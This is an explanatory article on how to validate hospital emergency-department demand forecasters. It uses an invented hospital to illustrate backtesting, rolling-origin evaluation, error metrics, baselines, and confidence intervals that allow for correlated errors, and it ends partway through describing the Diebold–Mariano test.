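# Validating a hospital demand forecaster on one hospital's history

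## Hospital demand forecasts and the claims made for them

A hospital demand forecast is an estimate of how many patients a hospital, or one part of it, will have to handle over the coming hours, days or weeks. Most published work concerns the emergency department, where patients arrive without an appointment, and the inpatient beds that some of them need. Managers want these forecasts because they must set rotas, bed allocations and operating lists before they know the demand. Without a forecasting model, they rely on averages of past counts, the calendar and their own judgement (Huang, Okonkwo and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Learning Versus Traditional Statistical Models for Emergency Department Volume Forecasting*).

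Researchers usually publish a forecaster with an accuracy figure, which usually comes from testing it on one hospital's past records. The figure may be correct for those records and still be a poor indication of how accurate the forecaster will be next winter or at another hospital.

### What hospitals forecast

The simplest target is arrivals, the number of people who register at the emergency department in an hour or a day. Huang and colleagues forecast daily arrivals seven days ahead at a department with about 31,000 visits a year, because most departments plan their staffing by the week. In *Early predicting of hospital admission using machine learning algorithms*, Antczak, Montgomery and colleagues (2026) used the same horizon and also forecast the more complex cases separately. For decisions within the day, Alenezi, Sameh and colleagues (2026) worked with hourly arrivals at a department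 in Madinah in *Predicting Emergency Department Patient Arrivals at Hospitals Using Machine Learning Techniques*.

How full a department is depends on both how many people arrive and how quickly they leave. Some researchers therefore forecast occupancy, the number of patients present at a given moment. *Forecasting emergency department occupancy with advanced machine learning models and multivariable input* compares models that do this 24 hours ahead. A cruder forecast may suit a shift manager better. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Jones, Walker and colleagues (2026) forecast whether the waiting room at the Mayo Clinic would be green (fewer than 15 people waiting), yellow (15 to 30) or red (31 or more) 4, 8 and 12 hours ahead.

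Much crowding starts further inside the hospital, where a lack of free inpatient beds keeps patients who need admission waiting in the emergency department. Vural, Ozaydin and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Forecasting of Boarding Patient Counts to Address ED Overcrowding*, forecast the number of these "boarding" patients six hours ahead. Poursoltan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective comparison of econometric, machine learning, and foundation models*, forecast one to four days ahead for two departments in San Diego, where staff consider the forecast at a daily meeting on discharges, transfers between hospitals and the surgery schedule.

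*Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (King, Farrington and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that helps bed planners at a London teaching hospital by forecasting emergency admissions over the next four and eight hours. The system estimates each current patient's chance of admission, combines those chances into a distribution for the total, and adds an allowance for people who have yet to arrive. The planners receive the forecast by email four times a day, at times that match their own capacity reports.

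Forecasting demand for ward beds also requires accounting for how long patients stay. *Data-Driven Bed Capacity Planning Using $M_t/G_t/\infty$ Queueing Models* (2025) combines arrival rates with lengths of stay to plan the long-term capacity of neonatal intensive care units, which is a different kind of decision from finding a bed the same day. Shi, Rostami-Tabar and Gartner (2025), in *Looking for the crystal ball in unscheduled care*, divide such decisions into operational planning (within the day, daily or weekly), tactical planning (usually monthly, up to a year) and strategic planning (one to ten years). They found that most research supports operational planning.

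### Inputs and model families

Most forecasters use the calendar. Of the 35 studies in *A systematic review of the modelling of patient arrivals in emergency departments*, 25 used inputs such as the hour, weekday, month or public holidays. Past arrival counts are also a common input. Huang and colleagues, for example, gave their models the number of arrivals 1, 3, 7, 14, 28 and 30 days earlier, along with running averages. Some forecasters add weather, local events, the number of inpatients or the number of scheduled operations. *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* (Crisafulli, del Río Mangada and colleagues, 2026) added tourism for a hospital in Palma de Mallorca.

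How useful an input is depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. The number of people in the waiting room now helps predict demand over the next four hours, but it is much less useful for predicting demand next Thursday.

Four families of model account for most of the work:

- Seasonal time-series models, such as SARIMA, project a series forward from its own recent values and its repeating weekly or yearly pattern.
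- Regression models add up the estimated effects of inputs such as weekday, month and temperature.
- Boosted trees, such as XGBoost, chain together many small decision rules, each one correcting errors left by the rules before it.
- Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of simple connected units; the LSTM, a common type in this field, carries information forward along a sequence of days or hours.

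A newer option is a model already trained on large amounts of other data. Poursoltan and colleagues tried one such model, Google's TimesFM, which is built for time series in general. In *Pre-trained large language models outperform statistics and machine learning*, Yen, Wu and colleagues (2025) report an advantage for language models.

Newer forecasting methods are not reliably more accurate than older ones. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, at a department that sees about 85 patients a day, daily forecasts were off by an average of 9.60 patients with SARIMA, 9.61 with XGBoost and 12.01 with the LSTM.

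### Four kinds of test at one invented hospital

Suppose a hospital called Eastbrook has about 200 emergency arrivals a day and good records from January 2021 to December 2025. An analyst there builds a model to forecast each day's arrivals a week ahead.

The analyst will probably start with a backtest, which replays past records and makes each forecast using only data that would have been available at the time. The analyst picks a past date, say 1 March 2023, withholds everything after it, forecasts the arrivals for 8 March and compares the forecast with the true count. Repeating this while moving the starting date forward is called rolling-origin evaluation. The average size of the miss is the mean absolute error, or MAE. An MAE of 12 patients means little until the analyst compares it with the MAE of a baseline, a simple rule that the model ought to beat, such as repeating the count from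 the same weekday last week. If the baseline's MAE is 16, the model's error is 4 patients smaller on average.

Temporal validation tests a model at the same hospital on a later period that the analyst did not use to build it. Here the analyst would use the records for 2021 to 2024 to make every choice, including the inputs and the family of model, and only then test on 2025. The replay of 2025 is a backtest, and it counts as temporal validation because 2025 had no influence on the model.

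External validation tests the model at a hospital whose data were not used to build it, here called Westbrook. The analyst can test a frozen model, which keeps every number as estimated at Eastbrook, or a refitted method, which means rerunning the same modelling procedure on Westbrook's records.

In prospective validation, the forecaster runs live. Every morning from January 2026, it produces a forecast from whatever data the hospital's systems hold at that hour, and the analyst stores the forecast before anyone can know the actual demand. If the staff do not see the forecasts, this is called a silent run.

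Papers differ in what they count as external validation. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) and *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms* (de Hond, Shah and colleagues, 2023) both include testing on a later period at the same hospital. Under their definition, Eastbrook's model could be "externally validated" using only Eastbrook's data. Both papers contrast this with internal validation, which tests a model on data from the same population it was built on, often by splitting one dataset into parts.

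### Five claims

With test results in hand, Eastbrook's analyst might claim any of the following:

- The forecaster would have worked at Eastbrook during the years in the records.
- The forecaster will work at Eastbrook next year.
- The method works elsewhere, so that an analyst who repeats the procedure on Westbrook's records will get a useful forecaster.
- The fitted model works elsewhere, so that Westbrook can install Eastbrook's model as it stands.
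- Using the forecaster improves care, for instance through shorter waits or fewer patients boarding.

A good backtest is direct evidence for the claim about past years. The claim about next year also assumes that next year will resemble the years in the records, which replaying those records cannot show. If an urgent care centre opens near Eastbrook in the spring, for example, the old weekday pattern may no longer hold. Temporal validation helps because it shows whether the model forecasts well in at least one later period that its builder had not used. But as Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) point out in *Targeted validation*, hospitals always use a model after the validation study, so some gap in time remains however well the study was designed.

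The gap between predicted and actual rates can be large. Van Calster and colleagues cite EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

Moving a model to another hospital raises a separate problem. Sperrin and colleagues imagine that Hospital A in Manchester uses a model to detect heart attacks in patients with chest pain, and that Hospital B in London then wants to use it too. B needs its own validation because its patients differ. They therefore object to calling any model "valid" without stating the population and setting. They were writing about risk predictions for individual patients, but the argument applies at least as well to forecasts of counts, since two hospitals can differ in catchment area, opening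 hours of nearby clinics and number of beds.

One of the two claims about working elsewhere can also be true when the other is false. If Westbrook sees 90 patients a day, a frozen model built around Eastbrook's 200 may be useless there, while the same method refitted to Westbrook's records does well. A good result for the refitted method therefore does not justify deploying the frozen model. Refitting does not guarantee good forecasts either. In Poursoltan and colleagues' study, XGBoost beat a two-week moving average at every horizon at one San Diego department, but at the other department it did worse than the moving average three and four days ahead.

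Whether the forecaster improves care depends on what people do with it. A correct warning of 230 arrivals won't improve care if Eastbrook has no spare nurse to call in. Poursoltan and colleagues' health system was using one of the models live, but they acknowledge that they did not measure its effect on boarding and that the procedures for acting on the forecasts were still unfinished during the study.

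Acting on a forecast also makes its accuracy harder to measure. Suppose Eastbrook's model predicts 60 boarding patients, staff bring forward some discharges, and only 45 patients board. The forecast counts as an error of 15 patients, even though it may have helped the hospital reduce boarding.

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (Wang, Qasem and colleagues, 2026) describes temporal, external and live testing as a cumulative pathway, which comes close to treating all three as necessary for every forecaster. Sperrin and colleagues disagree in part. They argue that a hospital that wants a model only for its own use has little to gain from testing it elsewhere, and that a thorough internal validation may be enough if the dataset is large and the researchers correct for overfitting. This seems right for a hospital building its own forecaster, provided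 that it also tests the model on later data. Eastbrook needs to know how well its forecaster will work next year and how it will affect care, but it can leave testing at Westbrook to people who want to sell or share the model.

Claims about a forecaster become a problem when they go beyond what was tested. Huang and colleagues tested at one department and describe their findings as "potentially generalizable" to similar ones. They also suggest that hospitals may not need complex AI tools to forecast accurately, which is a claim about methods at other hospitals. They do acknowledge in their limitations section that they did no external validation.

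### How common single-hospital testing is

Wang and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of machine learning for emergency department crowding and patient flow. Twenty-four (75%) used data from one emergency department, seven used data from several departments or a wider system, and the setting of one was unclear. Nine studies (28%) included temporal validation and four (13%) included external validation. One included a prospective evaluation in real time. None showed a measured improvement in how a real department ran.

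The review covers much more than demand forecasting, so these figures need careful interpretation. Most of the 32 studies predict delays, such as how long a patient will wait or stay, and none predicts simply the number of arrivals. In the review's study-by-study table, two of the four external validations concern waiting times and the other two concern crowding. The review's count of live evaluations also understates the total for the field, because the 32 studies don't include the systems that King and colleagues and Poursoltan and colleagues put into use.

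The older review, which covers 35 studies from 2004 to 2021, is the better guide for arrivals. Going by its descriptions of their data, 22 studies used a single hospital or health centre, nine used two to four hospitals, and two used data for a whole region. The number of sites in the remaining two is unclear from the descriptions. Even the nine studies with several hospitals did not necessarily validate their models externally, since researchers can fit and test a separate model at each site.

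Shi and colleagues cast the widest net, with 156 articles on unscheduled care published between 2000 and June 2023. Their set takes in ambulance calls and unplanned readmissions as well as emergency arrivals, and 68 of the articles deal with classification problems, such as whether a patient will return, rather than with counts over time. They found that:

- 93 articles (60%) did not use cross-validation, which repeats the test over several different splits of the data;
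- 98 (63%) compared the model with a benchmark;
- 14 (9%) measured whether the forecast was useful, in terms such as cost, waiting time or use of staff;
- 8 (5%) shared both their data and their code.

The first figure looks worse than it is. Since 121 of the articles tested on data held back from fitting, at least 58 must have run a proper held-out test without cross-validation. Their results may be sound, but many probably rest on a single stretch of time. The benchmark figure also looks worse for demand forecasting than it is. The 98 articles with a benchmark include 63 of the 76 that dealt with time-series or regression problems, which is more than four in five.

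No such allowance applies to the figure for sharing. Hospitals have good reasons to keep patient data private, but as a result outsiders can seldom rerun a published backtest to check its accuracy figure.

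## How a backtest on one hospital's records is run

In a backtest, the analyst repeatedly fits the model, makes forecasts and scores them. The analyst must choose how far ahead to forecast, how much history to use and how often to refit the model. Any of these choices can change the accuracy figure.

### Rolling-origin evaluation, step by step

Suppose that Eastbrook sets its rota every week, so its analyst wants a forecast for each of the next seven days. The forecast origin is the last day whose records the model may use, and the horizon is the number of days from there to the target day. With daily records from January 2021 to December 2025, the analyst could proceed like this:

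1. Set the first origin at 31 December 2022, which leaves two years of records for fitting.
2. Fit the model to the records up to the origin.
3. Forecast arrivals for 1 to 7 January 2023, using only inputs that the hospital would have had on 31 December (anything else is leakage).
4. Subtract each forecast from the actual count and store the seven errors.
5. Move the origin forward by seven days and go back to step 2.
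6. Stop when fewer than seven days of records remain, and average the stored errors.

This gives 156 separate test weeks. Moving the origin one day at a time would give 1,090 origins and 7,630 forecasts, but these overlap heavily and add less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. Daily steps do let the analyst separate the effect of the horizon from that of the weekday. With weekly steps, the origin always falls on the same weekday, so every one-day-ahead forecast at Eastbrook would be for a Sunday.

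*Greykite* (2022), a paper on LinkedIn's forecasting software, recommends making each test period as long as the forecast horizon and matching the conditions of real use as closely as possible. If Eastbrook's managers fix the rota at the end of Thursday for the week starting on Monday, they need forecasts 4 to 10 days ahead, so a test on forecasts 1 to 7 days ahead would be slightly easier than the real task.

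Scoring each horizon separately is also useful. In *A unified machine learning approach to time series forecasting applied to demand*, Vollmer, Glampson and colleagues (2020) tested forecasters at two London hospitals, St Mary's (about 208 emergency attendances a day) and Charing Cross (about 106). At Charing Cross, exponential smoothing, which forecasts from past counts and gives recent ones more weight, had an MAE of 10.46 patients one day ahead, 17.60 three days ahead and 14.55 seven days ahead. The three-day forecast was probably worst because the latest counts came from different weekdays than the day being forecast, whereas a seven-day forecast is for the same weekday as the day it is made. The MAE of a linear regression that included the weekday as an input stayed between 10.5 and 10.8 at all three horizons.

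The best type of model can also depend on the forecast horizon. At the hospital in Palma de Mallorca, Crisafulli and colleagues found that models using recent arrival counts were more accurate for horizons shorter than about a week. At two weeks or a month, models that used only outside information, such as the calendar and population, did as well or better.

### One split or many origins

A simpler design is to split the records once, fit the model on the earlier part and test it on the later part. Crisafulli and colleagues, for example, fitted their models on data from December 2015 to February 2018, used the following year to choose settings, and tested on the year from March 2019 to February 2020. Their main models did not need recent arrival counts, so one fit could supply forecasts for every shift in the test year. For a model that does need them, forecasting a whole year from one origin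 would be a very different task from forecasting next week.

Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, object that a single origin yields only one forecast at each horizon, and that the errors may reflect temporary conditions such as a holiday season. According to a guide from the R Project, one outlier or sudden change in level can also make a poor model beat a better one. If Eastbrook's only test week included a norovirus outbreak, a model that always forecasts too high might win. Tashman (2000), in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, recommended using rolling origins and several test periods, and re-estimating the model's coefficients as the origin moves.

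### How much history to use and how often to refit

As the origin moves forward, the analyst can keep all the earlier records (an expanding window) or drop the oldest ones (a fixed window). With an expanding window, Eastbrook's first fit would use two years of data and its last almost five. If the window were fixed at two years, fits at the end of 2025 would use no records from before late 2023.

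An expanding window suits short records because each model is fitted on all the data before its forecast. But the early models are fitted on less data, so the average error may overstate what the hospital would get from a model fitted on the full history. A fixed window keeps the amount of data constant and discards older patterns that may be out of date, but it also discards examples of rare events, so a one-year window contains only one Christmas.

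The second decision is what to do with each new week of data. Tashman distinguished between recalibrating a model, by estimating its coefficients again, and updating it, by feeding new counts into the existing model. Hewamalage and colleagues note that forecasters usually refit traditional models such as ARIMA at every origin, but tend to update machine learning models and retrain them only occasionally because training takes longer.

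Vollmer and colleagues measured how much it matters how often a model is refitted. They held back the last 730 days at both London hospitals and refitted each model at intervals ranging from every day to once for the whole period. At St Mary's, the MAE of the linear model was 14.27 with daily refitting and 14.60 with a single fit. At Charing Cross, it was 10.59 with either, and slightly higher at the intervals in between. A hospital with limited computing power could reasonably refit less often, at least while demand is fairly steady.

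Most machine-learning models also have hyperparameters, which are settings that the fitting procedure does not estimate, such as the number of trees in a boosted-tree model. The analyst has to choose them using data from before the test period. Crisafulli and colleagues set aside the middle year of their data for this.

### Why shuffled cross-validation is risky

Outside forecasting, the usual test is K-fold cross-validation. The analyst shuffles the records, divides them into K parts (often five or ten), fits the model on all but one part, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. This uses the data efficiently because every record is used for both fitting and testing. *On the use of cross validation for time series predictor evaluation* reports that forecasters traditionally reserve the end of the series for testing, while machine-learning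 researchers often cross-validate and pay little attention to the order of the data.

Shuffling hospital records can make the test too easy. Suppose influenza raises Eastbrook's arrivals for three weeks in January. After shuffling, the model may "forecast" 15 January when it has already been fitted to 14 and 16 January. It only has to fill a gap in a surge that is already in its data, whereas the hospital needs to know about the surge in advance. A steady rise in demand causes a similar problem, because estimating a missing day in 2023 from the days around it is easier than extending the trend into 2026. Shuffling also leaves the series full of gaps, and some models, including standard exponential smoothing, can't run properly on such a series.

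Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, nevertheless defend cross-validation for purely autoregressive models whose errors are uncorrelated with one another. Such a model forecasts only from a fixed number of past values of the same series, and uncorrelated errors mean that it has already accounted for the dependence between nearby days. When these conditions held in their simulations, cross-validation estimated the error better than holding out the end of the series did. Hewamalage and colleagues add that the result covers only stationary series, whose average, spread and day-to-day dependence stay the same over time. They suggest checking the leftover errors for correlation over time with a Ljung–Box test, a standard test for this purpose. If correlation remains, cross-validation will tend to understate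 the true error.

Even this defence has a gap. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, considers the version that leaves out one day at a time. Let $\mu_i$ be the expected count on day $i$, $\varepsilon_i$ the chance variation around it (with variance $\sigma^2$), and $\tilde\mu_{-i}$ the prediction from a model fitted without day $i$ as a target. Over $T$ days, the expected cross-validation score is

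$$\sigma^2+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}E(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_{-i})^2-\frac{2}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}E(\tilde\mu_{-i}\,\varepsilon_i).$$

The middle term is the model's real inaccuracy, which the analyst wants to compare between models. The last term ought to be zero but usually isn't in a time series, because day $i$'s count, though no longer a target, remains in the fitting data as an input for day $i+1$. A chance surge on day $i$ therefore influences the coefficients used to predict it. This doesn't happen for the last day of the series, which has no later days to affect. It also doesn't happen for any scored day in a rolling-origin test, because the model has used nothing after the origin.

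Lusompa's bias fades as the series gets longer, so it should matter little to a hospital with five years of daily counts. Changes over time are a bigger concern. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, took 62 real series from various fields and hid the last 30% of each. They used eleven testing methods on the first 70% to estimate a model's error, then compared the estimates with its actual error on the hidden part. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the error. Ordinary shuffled cross-validation had the best average rank on the 31 stationary series, but it was among the worst on the 31 non-stationary ones, where tests that kept the data in time order did best.

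Emergency arrivals often have a trend, and any record that spans 2020 contains an abrupt drop. Most hospital forecasters also use calendar or weather inputs, so they are not purely autoregressive. With several years of daily data, shuffling has little benefit, and a time-ordered test is safer.

### Measuring the errors

Write $y_t$ for the actual count on day $t$, $\hat y_t$ for the forecast and $n$ for the number of forecasts. The three common measures are:

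$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|y_t-\hat y_t|$$

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}$$

$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|y_t-\hat y_t|}{y_t}$$

Both MAE and RMSE (root mean squared error) are measured in patients, but RMSE gives large misses more weight. Suppose one forecaster misses by 10 patients on each of four days, and another misses by 4, 4, 4 and 28. Both have an MAE of 10, but their RMSEs are 10 and 14.4. If Eastbrook can absorb small errors but has to open a corridor ward when the forecast is 28 too low, RMSE is closer to what its managers care about.

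The best forecast also depends on which measure is used. The median of the possible counts minimises the expected absolute error, and the mean minimises the expected squared error. The median and mean are usually close for daily arrivals, but they can be further apart for the number of boarding patients, which may be low on most days and very high on a few. Neither measure shows whether forecasts are too high or too low, so it helps to report the average signed error as well.

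MAPE expresses each error as a percentage of that day's count. An error of 20 patients counts as 12.5% on a day with 160 arrivals and 8.3% on a day with 240, so errors on quiet days weigh more, although hospital staff usually worry more about busy days. MAPE also makes the same error look larger at a smaller hospital, and it is undefined for any hour with no arrivals.

Some forecasters produce a probability for each possible count instead of a single number. A common score for these is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

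$$\text{CRPS}=E|Y-y|-\tfrac{1}{2}E|Y-Y'|$$

Here $y$ is the actual count, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are two independent random draws from the forecast distribution. Lower scores are better. The first term penalises probability placed far from the actual count. The second lowers the score when the forecast is spread out, so that honestly stated uncertainty is not penalised too heavily. Suppose Eastbrook's forecaster gives a 50% chance each to 190 and 210 arrivals, and 210 people arrive. The draws differ from the actual count by 10 on average and from each other by 10 on average, so the score is 10 − 10/2 = 5. A forecast of exactly 200 would score 10, since the CRPS of a single number is its absolute error.

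The CRPS is a "proper" score, meaning that it gives forecasters an incentive to state what they believe (*Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, 2017). *Probabilistic Forecasting of Patient Waiting Times in an Emergency Department* (2020) uses it to compare methods that forecast a range of waiting times for each patient. The scores were notably worse for patients who waited exceptionally long, which an average over all patients would not have shown.

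### Baselines and skill

The simplest baseline, the naive forecast, repeats the last known count. For emergency arrivals this is too easy to beat, because it uses Sunday's count to forecast Monday, often the busiest day. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore recommend a seasonal-naive baseline for any series with a clear repeating pattern. For daily arrivals up to seven days ahead, this is the same-weekday rule already used at Eastbrook:

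$$\hat y_{t+h}=y_{t+h-7},\qquad h=1,\dots,7$$

where $t$ is the origin and $h$ the horizon. The baseline has to run through the same loop as the model, with the same origins and the same scored days.

A skill score expresses the comparison as one number. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, describes it as the improvement over a reference forecast, divided by the improvement that a perfect forecast would bring. With MAE, a perfect forecast scores zero, so

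$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{MAE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{MAE}_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

Eastbrook's model has an MAE of 12 against the baseline's 16, which gives it a skill of 25%. A skill of 100% is out of reach because daily arrivals vary partly by chance. If patients arrived independently of one another at an average of 200 a day, even a forecaster who knew that average exactly would miss by about 11 patients a day.

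Skill also depends on which baseline the analyst picks. A forecast that repeats last Tuesday's count also repeats that day's random variation, so an average of the last four Tuesdays will often be harder to beat. Antczak and colleagues included a seasonal-naive baseline at their Australian hospital, which had about 54 arrivals a day in their data. All three of their models beat it over a seven-day horizon, and XGBoost had the lowest error for total arrivals, with an MAE of 6.63.

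### Five models at one department

In a recent study that combines these choices, Huang and colleagues used records covering 3,202 consecutive days, from 27 March 2017 to 31 December 2025. At each origin, they fitted the models on the previous 365 days and forecast the next seven. If testing began as early as the 365-day fitting window allows, the first forecasts were for the week starting 27 March 2018.

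The team compared SARIMA, ARIMA (SARIMA without the repeating seasonal pattern), XGBoost, LightGBM (a faster variety of boosted trees) and an LSTM. They chose the hyperparameters on the earliest part of the data and then kept them fixed.

| Model | MAE | RMSE | MAPE | Days within 10 patients | Days within 20 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | 9.60 | 12.76 | 13.82% | 60.4% | 90.3% |
| XGBoost | 9.61 | 12.63 | 13.82% | 61.3% | 90.4% |
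| LightGBM | 9.64 | 12.68 | 13.88% | 60.4% | 90.6% |
| ARIMA | 10.54 | 13.85 | 14.93% | 56.9% | 87.4% |
| LSTM | 12.01 | 15.83 | 17.27% | 51.6% | 83.3% |

SARIMA has the lowest MAE, XGBoost has the lowest RMSE, and LightGBM has the most days with a forecast within 20 patients of the actual number, but the differences between the three are tiny and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. XGBoost did not differ significantly from SARIMA or LightGBM on a Diebold–Mariano test, which compares two forecasters' errors while allowing for correlation between nearby days. It did perform significantly better than ARIMA and the LSTM.

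Huang and colleagues report 453 weekly forecast windows, but only 2,837 days remain after the first 365, enough for 405 separate weeks. The paper does not explain the difference. Skipping only the first 30 days, the longest lag in the models' inputs of past counts, would leave enough days for 453 weeks, but this explanation is a guess.

The LSTM's last place may be largely due to the training window. Each training example needed 30 days of input and 7 days of outcomes, so a 365-day window could supply at most 329 examples, nearly all of them overlapping. The researchers mention limited data as a possible reason. An expanding window would have given the LSTM several times as much data by 2025, but this test can't show how it would then have ranked.

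None of the five models is a naive baseline. The closest comparison in the paper is $R^2$, a skill score that measures how much of the squared error a model removes compared with forecasting the overall average every day. XGBoost scored 0.52, but the overall average is a very weak baseline because it gives even Mondays and Saturdays the same forecast.

Together, the published RMSE and $R^2$ imply that forecasting the average every day would have had an RMSE of about 18 patients. If the daily counts roughly followed a bell curve, that forecast would have come within 20 patients on about 73% of days. The leading models did so on 90% of days, which is clearly better, but a margin of 20 is wide for a department that sees about 85 patients a day. It is unknown how often using last week's count as the forecast would have come within 20 patients, and a manager would need that figure before deciding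 whether to build any model at all.

The measured error also depends on which days are scored. Huang and colleagues kept the pandemic in their data, so their averages include the collapse in visits in early 2020. Crisafulli and colleagues left out March 2020 to December 2021, and Antczak and colleagues replaced the disrupted period with counts generated by another model. Keeping the real counts gives a more accurate picture of what the hospital would have experienced. Because the three studies handled the pandemic differently, their error figures are not directly comparable.

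Huang and colleagues ranked five procedures on one department's past records, forecasting one to seven days ahead and refitting every week on the latest 365 days. SARIMA's MAE of 9.60 comes from hundreds of separate fits, so it does not measure how a single fitted model would perform if a hospital installed it and never refitted it. *Greykite* treats the average error over many forecast origins as a reliable estimate of future error, but Hewamalage and colleagues warn that even a time-ordered test will grossly underestimate future error if the series changes abruptly in a way that the records do not contain.

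## How much evidence a few years of records contain

Huang and colleagues found an MAE of 9.60 patients for SARIMA. Its 95% confidence interval is 9.29 to 9.91. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true long-run average. This one is narrow because the study has nearly 3,000 daily errors. But errors on neighbouring days often share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated errors.

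### Why errors on neighbouring days are related

Suppose Eastbrook's analyst forecasts the coming week's demand on a Saturday night, and an influenza outbreak begins on Tuesday. The forecasts for Tuesday to Saturday will probably all be too low, so one outbreak produces five errors. A two-week staff shortage at a nearby clinic, or a slow rise in demand that the model misses, could keep the forecasts too low for longer.

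Some of this dependence is unavoidable. Even the best possible forecasts made $q$ days ahead can have errors that are correlated up to $q-1$ days apart (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024, *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*). A better model can remove some of the rest. Whitt and Zhang (2019), in *Forecasting arrivals and occupancy levels in an emergency department*, studied daily arrivals at Rambam Hospital in Haifa. The errors from a regression on calendar and weather inputs drifted upwards and were positively correlated over time. A SARIMAX model, which added recent arrival counts to the same inputs, left no significant correlation.

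A short record can hide a trend or dependence between days. In an earlier paper, Whitt and Zhang tested 25 weeks of Rambam's data for both, and neither was statistically significant. With 200 weeks of data, they found both. Average daily arrivals were rising by about one patient every 100 days, so the increase over 25 weeks was less than two patients a day.

Errors can also be related in size even when they are unrelated in direction. In an unsettled week, a forecast may be 25 patients too high on Monday and 25 too low on Tuesday. *Forecasting demand of emergency care* (2002), a study of beds occupied by emergency patients, found periods of high volatility, when large errors came close together. Such clustering also makes the MAE less certain.

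### Reworking the published intervals

If $n$ daily errors were independent, the 95% interval for the MAE would be

$$\text{MAE}\pm1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},\qquad s=\sqrt{\text{RMSE}^2-\text{MAE}^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the absolute errors. For SARIMA, $s=\sqrt{12.76^2-9.60^2}$, or about 8.4 patients. With 2,835 days, the interval is 9.60 ± 0.31, which matches the published 9.29 to 9.91. The same calculation reproduces the other four models' intervals to within 0.01. The published intervals are therefore as wide as they would be if every day were an independent test.

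Those 2,835 days are the 405 full weeks left after the first fitting window. The paper reports 453 windows, but that count is inconsistent with its intervals, because 453 windows would cover 3,171 days and give SARIMA an interval of 9.31 to 9.89.

Huang and colleagues' published intervals appear to summarize daily errors, although their methods section describes them as a summary of weekly MAEs, one for each seven-day forecast. The middle half of SARIMA's errors spans 9.48 patients, whereas the middle half of weekly averages of independent daily errors would span only about 4. Weekly MAEs would have been a better choice, because averaging over a week first allows for dependence between the days within it.

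### Effective sample size

A simple correction replaces the number of days with the number of independent days that would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the lag-one correlation, the correlation between one day's value and the next day's. *Accounting for Autocorrelation*, a tutorial on climate statistics, applies the formula to 160 seasonal temperatures with a lag-one correlation of 0.91 and finds that they are equivalent to about seven independent values.

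Huang and colleagues do not report $\rho$ for their errors, so the values below are only illustrations.

| Lag-one correlation of absolute errors | Effective number of days | 95% interval for SARIMA's MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,835 | 9.60 ± 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 2,320 | 9.60 ± 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 1,527 | 9.60 ± 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 945 | 9.60 ± 0.54 |

The relevant correlation is that of the absolute errors, because the MAE averages them. The correlation of the arrival counts would usually exaggerate the problem, because much of that correlation comes from weekly and seasonal patterns that the model already predicts. The correlation of the signed errors can also mislead. If they follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3, their absolute values have a correlation of only about 0.08. A correlation of 0.3 between absolute errors would therefore be fairly high in an ordinary year, but it is plausible for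 a period that includes the pandemic.

The data-analysis language NCL has a function, *equiv_sample_size*, that makes this correction. Its documentation restricts it to "red noise" and advises having at least 50 values. In red noise, the correlation shrinks by the same factor at each step. If it is 0.3 after one day, it is 0.09 after two and below 0.01 after four. The formula can therefore allow for a few bad days in a row, but not for a whole winter of unusually poor forecasts.

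### Block bootstrap

The block bootstrap estimates the uncertainty without assuming that the correlation fades in a particular way. For Eastbrook's 156 test weeks, the analyst could:

1. Divide the daily errors into blocks of consecutive days, for example 39 blocks of four weeks.
2. Draw 39 blocks at random, allowing the same block to come up more than once.
3. Join them into a new series and calculate its MAE.
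4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the MAEs.

Because each block keeps its days in order, a two-week outbreak usually stays in one piece. An ordinary bootstrap, which draws single days, would break it up and make the interval too narrow.

*Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) warns that the result can depend heavily on the length of the blocks. Short blocks split long outbreaks, but lengthening them leaves fewer to draw from. If Eastbrook's analyst used whole years to preserve the winters, they would have three blocks and only ten possible combinations of them. It is sensible to try several lengths and report how much the interval changes.

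*Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) suggests comparing two forecasters by calculating a block-bootstrap interval for each one's MAE and checking whether the intervals overlap. This test is conservative because it ignores the tendency of two models to make large errors on the same days. Resampling the daily difference between their errors accounts for this tendency and can detect a smaller gap. Both methods assume that the errors behave the same way throughout the series, so neither can represent a kind of winter missing from the records.

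### The Diebold–Mariano test

The Diebold–Mariano test also works with daily differences. Let $e_{1,t}$ and $e_{2,t}$ be two models' errors on day $t$, and let $L$ be the chosen penalty, such as the absolute or squared error. The test uses

$$d_t=L(e_{1,t})-L(e_{2,t}),\qquad DM=\sqrt n\,\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma},$$

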